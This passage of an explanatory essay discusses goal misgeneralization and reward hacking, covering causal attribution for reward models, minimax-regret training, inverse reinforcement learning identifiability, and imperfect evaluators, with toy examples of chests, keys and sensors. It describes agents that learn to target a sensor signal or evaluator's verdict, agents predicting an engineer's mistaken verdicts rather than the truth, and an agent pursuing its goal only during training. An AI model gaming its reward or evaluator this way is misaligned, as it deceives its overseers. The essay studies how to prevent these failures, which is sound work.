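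In one example, a reward model scored two explanations of why leaves change colour. It gave −3.031 to a long, well-formatted answer that included a made-up "autumn hormone" and −3.047 to a short, correct one, so the wrong answer scored slightly higher. With the style neurons fixed, the wrong answer scored −3.125 and the correct one scored higher, at −3.063.

The overall results were more mixed. On hard comparisons where the worse answer had the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for another. Both models became slightly less accurate on comparisons where the better answer had fewer paragraphs.

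### From the key to the verdict

None of these methods says which link in a longer chain of causes should be the goal. An invented version of the chest rooms, in which a person replaces the sensor, makes the problem clear:

key in hand → chest open → evaluator's verdict → reward

Suppose an agent with a key opens the chest 90% of the time, and an agent without one never does. The evaluator approves 95% of open chests and mistakenly approves 5% of shut ones. The reward is 1 if the evaluator approves and 0 otherwise. The chest always stands against a wall, and the agent ends an episode at the wall only if it has opened the chest. Moving the agent to or from the wall after that does not affect the chest or the evaluator's verdict.

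In the training records, the wall predicts reward exactly as well as the chest does. The agent gets the reward 95% of the time when it ends at the wall and 5% of the time when it does not. But intervening to move the agent to the wall does not change its chance of reward, while opening the chest raises that chance from 0.05 to 0.95. Giving the agent a key raises it from 0.05 to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, a total effect of 0.81, and switching the verdict raises it from 0 to 1.

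For the direct effects, an investigator changes one variable and holds all the others on the list fixed:

| Variable | Total effect on reward | Direct effect, with the verdict on the list | Direct effect, with the verdict left off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ends at the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key in hand | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Chest open | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Evaluator's verdict | 1 | 1 | – |

The wall gets no credit under any measure, so attribution does remove the feature that only correlates with reward. Measured by total effect, the key, the chest and the verdict all cause reward. Choosing the cause with the largest total effect would select the verdict, because each earlier cause sometimes fails to produce the next.

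An agent that valued only the direct causes of reward would not collect spare keys for their own sake, because having a key makes no difference to the reward once the chest is open or shut. This is an improvement on the agents that did collect them. But the agent would not value an open chest for its own sake either, even though that is what the designers wanted, because opening the chest makes no difference once the verdict is fixed. It would value only the verdict, which is the one direct cause of reward.

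The chest has the largest direct effect only if the designers leave the verdict off the list. If they left off the chest as well, the key would have the largest, at 0.81. If they instead kept the verdict and added the number that a computer records after it, that number would replace the verdict, much as the camera's image replaced the magic box in Cohen's thought experiment. In this chain, the last listed variable before the reward always has the largest direct effect. Attribution can therefore remove correlates and demote upstream proxies, but whether it singles out the intended outcome depends on which variables the designers include.

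The evaluator can also still make mistakes when the verdict is left off the list. Suppose the agent can prop up a picture of an open chest, and the evaluator then approves a shut chest 95% of the time instead of 5%. With the verdict off the list and the chest shut, the picture has a direct effect of 0.90, as large as the effect of opening the chest without the picture. Reward models for language models have the same problem. They receive the question and the answer but not the rater's reasons, so a feature that misleads raters can look like a direct cause of quality.

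### Choosing the variables

Defenders of causal methods can answer that designers often know which variables to include. Designers who want an open chest know they do not want a picture of one, and those who want accurate answers know they do not want flattery. Writing this down is an ordinary part of specifying a task. It is also easier than listing every possible proxy, because a designer who names the intended outcome can treat everything else as irrelevant.

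The results of Srivastava and colleagues support this answer, because their reward model became more robust to many changes of style even though its designers never listed length, formatting or any other unwanted feature. The method also worked when a weaker language model chose the attributes and rewrote the answers. Accuracy was then 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for the earlier method, and averaged 67.9% on the altered texts, compared with 64.7%. Designers therefore may not need an exceptionally capable system to choose useful variables.

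Other work suggests that designers can train a reward model to track a single wanted cause and test it for unwanted ones. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) measures how well an answer matches the intention behind the question and uses this as an extra training signal. This improved a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6%. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer to neutralize features such as tone and formatting while keeping its content, then measures how much the reward model's preference changes. A large change suggests that the model relies on style.

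This answer is convincing for reward models when the designers can recognize the outcome they want, but less convincing for an agent that works out the causes of its reward for itself. Designers choose a reward model's inputs and can leave out the verdict, but that does not remove it from the agent's world model, because a capable agent may learn about the evaluator simply by acting in a world that contains one.

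Even for reward models, naming a variable is easier than measuring it. Anyone can look inside a chest, but the engineer who reviewed the adversarial programs could not tell which ones were faulty. Adding "the program is correct" to the list of variables would not have helped the engineer label them. A language model could rewrite each program to make it more correct or less correct, but if it missed the same faults as the engineer, the reward model would learn to give high scores to programs that only looked correct.

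## Training across varied interventions

Designers can vary the training environment until an agent with any goal other than the intended one loses some reward, instead of naming the variable the agent should value. Each new arrangement of the lamp, the keys and the chest is an intervention on that environment. With enough different arrangements, an agent that pursues anything except an open chest will sometimes miss out on reward. This approach works well against some proxies, but it can strengthen others.

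### Randomly placed coins

The CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level because the coin had always been there during training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past it in the test, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. They separately counted agents that died or got stuck, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

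The original agents had already trained on a huge number of levels. The obstacles and enemies varied between levels, but the coin's position relative to the end did not. Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing the failure takes "diversity of a different sort".

The amount of variation also matters. In the first maze game, the cheese appeared at random during training within a region around the top right corner, and this region was larger for some agents than for others. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used the corner as a proxy unless the region was quite large. One likely reason is that going to the corner first adds only a few steps when the cheese is nearby.

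### Why average reward neglects rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. It calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount C. In a "non-distinguishing" level, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that is optimal for the proxy everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If a share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing,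 it can lose more than βC there.

For example, suppose the lamp is away from the chest in 1% of the training rooms. An agent that takes its key to the lamp gets an average reward of 0.99, so training may end with that agent if the allowed shortfall is 0.02. If the lamp is away from the chest in 90% of rooms after training, the agent's average reward falls to 0.10.

The alternative is to train for minimax expected regret. A program called the adversary searches for training levels where the agent's regret is as high as possible, and the agent learns to minimize its regret in those levels. The lamp agent has an average regret of 0.01 in the original training rooms, but the adversary can raise this to 1 by choosing only rooms where the lamp and the chest are apart.

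By Theorem 2, if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return is within ε of the best possible for any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. An agent that can see which level it is in could be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every mix.

The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot tell some levels apart. Suppose two rooms look identical, but the left lever opens the chest in one and the right lever opens it in the other, and the agent may pull only one lever. No agent can get its worst-case regret below 0.5, so this kind of training does not reward it for reducing its regret below that level in other rooms.

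An adversary that looked only for low returns would not work as well, because it could choose unsolvable levels. In most training runs of a maze experiment, about 80% of the levels this adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary generated levels. The agents learned little, even about ordinary mazes. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero in an unsolvable level.

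### Finding and amplifying the rare levels

The researchers tested these ideas in three games on 13 × 13 grids. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator. The standard method, domain randomization, samples training levels from a fixed mix. The table shows roughly how many distinguishing levels it needed to avoid goal misgeneralization:

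| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed with domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese | Top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese | Dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Keys | 10% |

The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun would therefore have been too little in two of these games.

The researchers compared domain randomization with two methods that search for levels where the agent has high regret. The first, a form of prioritized level replay, stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. If 0.1% of levels are distinguishing, a random set of this size would contain about four. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in those four and low regret in the ordinary levels it has mastered, so the method keeps the four and gradually adds more distinguishing levels. The second method, ACCEL, also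 makes edited copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, it could make edits such as moving a wall, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need an estimate of the agent's regret. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its current average return there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best possible return exactly, which in the keys and chests game meant checking 21,600 orders in which the objects could be collected.

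With cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three games, even at 0.001%. This is strong evidence that a training method can find and amplify a rare signal even when no one specifies the proxy.

Training longer with domain randomization was a poor substitute for using regret-based methods. When 0.1% of the dish game's levels were distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually overcame the problem after more than 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

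The encoding of the agent's input also affected which goal it learned. The main version of the dish game encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn as a goal. With only one copy of the dish's position, all the methods were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Regret-based training can therefore counteract some of a network's bias towards a proxy.

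### Where the search failed

ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomization in the keys and chests game. Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. The agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the adversary failed to select the levels that would have corrected it.

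The regret-based methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. If the original mix contained none, the adversary had to create them before it could amplify them. When its edits could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL could avoid goal misgeneralization even in this case.

Agents that did well on average could also fail in particular cases. The researchers tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions, and some agents trained with regret-based methods did badly when the cheese was in certain places. In another experiment, distinguishing levels had the cheese only in a small region around the corner. Agents trained with domain randomization did poorly for every region size tested, while those trained with regret-based methods sometimes learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze.

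### What an observer can infer

A training reward can favour one goal over another only if the two goals call for different behaviour somewhere in training. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore relevant, because it infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in inferring a reward function from behaviour. The first comes from adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and is mostly harmless because neither change affects which policy is best. The second arises when two different reward functions fit the same behaviour in the environments an observer has seen. They prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions change the state can remove the second kind, using a number of environments that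 grows only logarithmically. If the experimenter can choose only from a fixed list, a simple algorithm that keeps picking the most informative environment is close to optimal.

If an agent's choices are partly random, observing it in two environments can be enough to identify its goal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that maximize reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices. Such an agent sometimes takes every action but takes better actions more often, so an observer can infer from its choices how much better one action is than another.

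For example, suppose an agent can take a key or leave it. If it takes the key, the chest opens on the next step and the episode ends. Let k be the agent's reward for having the key and c its reward for an open chest, and suppose that leaving the key earns nothing. With λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the probability that the agent takes the key is

σ(k + 0.9c)

where σ is the logistic function. If the agent takes the key 71% of the time, then k + 0.9c = 0.9. It might value only the chest (k = 0, c = 1), only the key (k = 0.9, c = 0) or some mixture of the two.

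If the lock jams half the time, the probability becomes σ(k + 0.45c). That is 61% for the agent that values only the chest and still 71% for the one that values only the key. An observer who sees 61% can solve the two equations to get k = 0 and c = 1. Halving the discount factor instead of jamming the lock would give the same equations.

To extend this to any finite environment, Cao and colleagues first show how much a single environment leaves open. For any policy π that takes every action with some probability, and any function v that gives each state a number, π is optimal for the reward function

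r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and the sum covers every s′. The number v(s) is the total value the agent expects from state s onwards. An observer who sees only the policy does not know v, so in an environment with n states, the n values of v are undetermined.

A second environment gives another formula for the same reward function, with its own unknown values. Setting the two equal produces one equation for each combination of state and action. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that an observer can check:

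*Suppose two agents optimize the same reward function in two environments with the same n states and the same actions. An observer who knows their policies can recover the reward function up to a constant if and only if the matrix made by stacking the rows*

[I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ]

*for every action a has rank 2n − 1.*

T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, and I is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of independent equations. There are 2n unknown values, so a rank of 2n − 1 leaves only one number undetermined, and changing it only adds a constant to the reward.

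Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a grid with 100 squares. A random step to a neighbouring square replaced the agent's move 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The condition held (the matrix had rank 199), and the recovered reward function matched the true one up to a constant.

They also prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the exact reward function if part of the state changes independently of the agent and everything else. For example, an agent that gains a bonus whenever the wind blows north behaves just like one that doesn't, because neither can affect the wind. This ambiguity does not always matter. In a grid with wind, they could not recover the exact reward function from four agents that had learned under different wind patterns, but the function they did recover still produced an optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

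This second result is closer to what designers need, because an agent's goal does not have to match theirs exactly as long as it leads to the same behaviour wherever the agent will act. Rolland and colleagues prove that two environments guarantee the same behaviour in a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward function.

### Why identifying a reward does not instil it

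An observer may be able to identify the training reward even if the trained agent has not adopted it as a goal. The theory covers whether an observer can identify the reward function of an agent that already optimizes one. In training, the designers know the reward function but are uncertain about the agent's goal.

If the training environments meet the rank condition, an agent with a genuinely different goal could not behave perfectly in all of them, but it might come close. Suppose the lock in the example jams only 1% of the time instead of half the time. The agent that values only the chest then takes the key 70.9% of the time, and the one that values only the key takes it 71.1% of the time. An observer with unlimited data could tell them apart, but training that tolerates small losses would do little to favour either. Observers face a similar problem. Cao and colleagues warn that when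 two environments are too alike, small errors in estimating a policy can lead to large errors in the reward function.

A trained agent may also pursue different goals in different settings. It might learn to go to the chest in the kinds of room where training moved the lamp, but still go to the lamp in an unfamiliar kind of room. An observer who assumed the agent had a single goal would wrongly conclude from the training rooms that the goal was the chest.

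Nor would it help if the agent made the observer's inference itself, unless something tied its goal to the conclusion.

### What designers can vary

To separate two goals, designers have to be able to change one without the other. This is easy for the lamp. Spare keys make it possible for an upstream proxy such as collecting keys, because picking up the extra ones delays the reward. If rooms with spare keys are common enough, training will favour an agent that takes only the keys it needs. Jammed locks would help too, because a key that can't open a lock doesn't lead to any reward.

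Designers can test for a particular proxy only if they already suspect it. Random variation makes them less dependent on such guesses, because a simulator that places every object independently will separate the lamp from the chest even if nobody suspected the lamp. An adversary that searches for environments where the agent's regret is high reduces this dependence further. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests that more capable AI systems may also make better adversaries, so the method could improve along with the agents it trains.

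But someone still has to decide what the simulator can change. If it always draws the lamp as part of the chest, no adversary can separate them. An agent that works in the real world may also depend on features that its designers cannot safely or cheaply alter. Training can also never vary whether the agent is in training, so an agent whose goal was to open chests only during training would earn the same training rewards as an agent with the intended goal.

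When no distinguishing situations are available before deployment, the paper suggests that other approaches may be needed, such as having the agent detect that a situation is unfamiliar and ask an expert what to do.

### When the signal and the outcome differ

Varied training can backfire with a downstream proxy, because the training reward follows the proxy whenever it differs from the intended outcome. Suppose designers want to separate an open chest from the sensor's signal, so in 5% of the training rooms they wire the sensor backwards. It then signals only while the lid is shut:

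| Agent's goal | Reward in ordinary rooms (95%) | Reward in rooms with a backwards sensor (5%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chest | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Signal from the sensor | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The new rooms separate the two goals, but the agent with the wrong goal earns more in them. Without these rooms, both agents would have earned 1 in every room.

A regret-seeking adversary would make this worse. It would measure regret by the training reward, so an agent that opened the chest would have a regret of 1 in rooms with a backwards sensor and 0 elsewhere. The adversary would choose more of these rooms until the agent learned to leave the chest shut. Ordinary training might have tolerated a loss of 0.05 and left the agent with the intended goal. The guarantee in the minimax regret paper avoids this problem by assuming that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but the paper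 acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

Extra variety in training can do harm. Friedl and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that learnable mistakes in training make every robustly capable agent an evaluation simulator. A learnable mistake about one question in one training situation is enough. Adding situations to the training set can introduce such a mistake but cannot remove an existing one, so it may rule out an honest agent that the original set allowed.

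For example, suppose the developers add the 100 adversarial programs to the 1,000 training programs and still reward the agent for matching the engineer's verdicts, 80 of which are wrong on the added programs. An agent that reports the truth now earns 1,020 of 1,100 points, or about 93%, while one that predicts the engineer's verdicts can earn all 1,100.

### What better evaluation would change

An evaluator that was right in every situation would remove the problem. Its verdicts would always match the truth, so it would make no difference whether an agent aimed to report the truth or predict the verdict.

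An imperfect evaluator can also reward honesty, provided its most likely verdict is correct for each kind of case that the agent can recognize. The engineer approves 70% of programs with a certain rounding error, so an agent earns more by calling them correct. If better tools reduced the approval rate to 40%, the agent would earn an average of 0.6 for calling them faulty and 0.4 for calling them correct, so training would favour the truth even though the engineer still made many mistakes.

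Adding more evaluators with the same weakness would not help, because majority voting improves accuracy only when each evaluator is right more than half the time. If three engineers each independently approved 70% of these programs, the majority would approve about 78% of them. If each approved 40%, the majority would approve only about 35%.

Designers can also check some of the outcomes directly. Suppose they look inside one chest in ten, chosen at random, in the rooms with a backwards sensor. Whatever the sensor reads, they give a reward of 1 if the chest is open and a penalty if it is shut. An agent that opens the chest then earns an average of 0.1 in these rooms. An agent that leaves it shut earns 0.9 minus a tenth of the penalty, so a penalty above 8 makes opening the chest the better choice. This works only if the agent cannot predict which chests will be checked and the designers can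 recognize the right outcome. They can tell whether a chest is open, but a second engineer who checks an adversarial program may repeat the first engineer's mistake.

Better evaluation also makes varied training more useful, because designers can include harder situations without rewarding wrong answers. But Theorem 5.2 still applies if the improved evaluator is right throughout training and wrong in some situation outside it.
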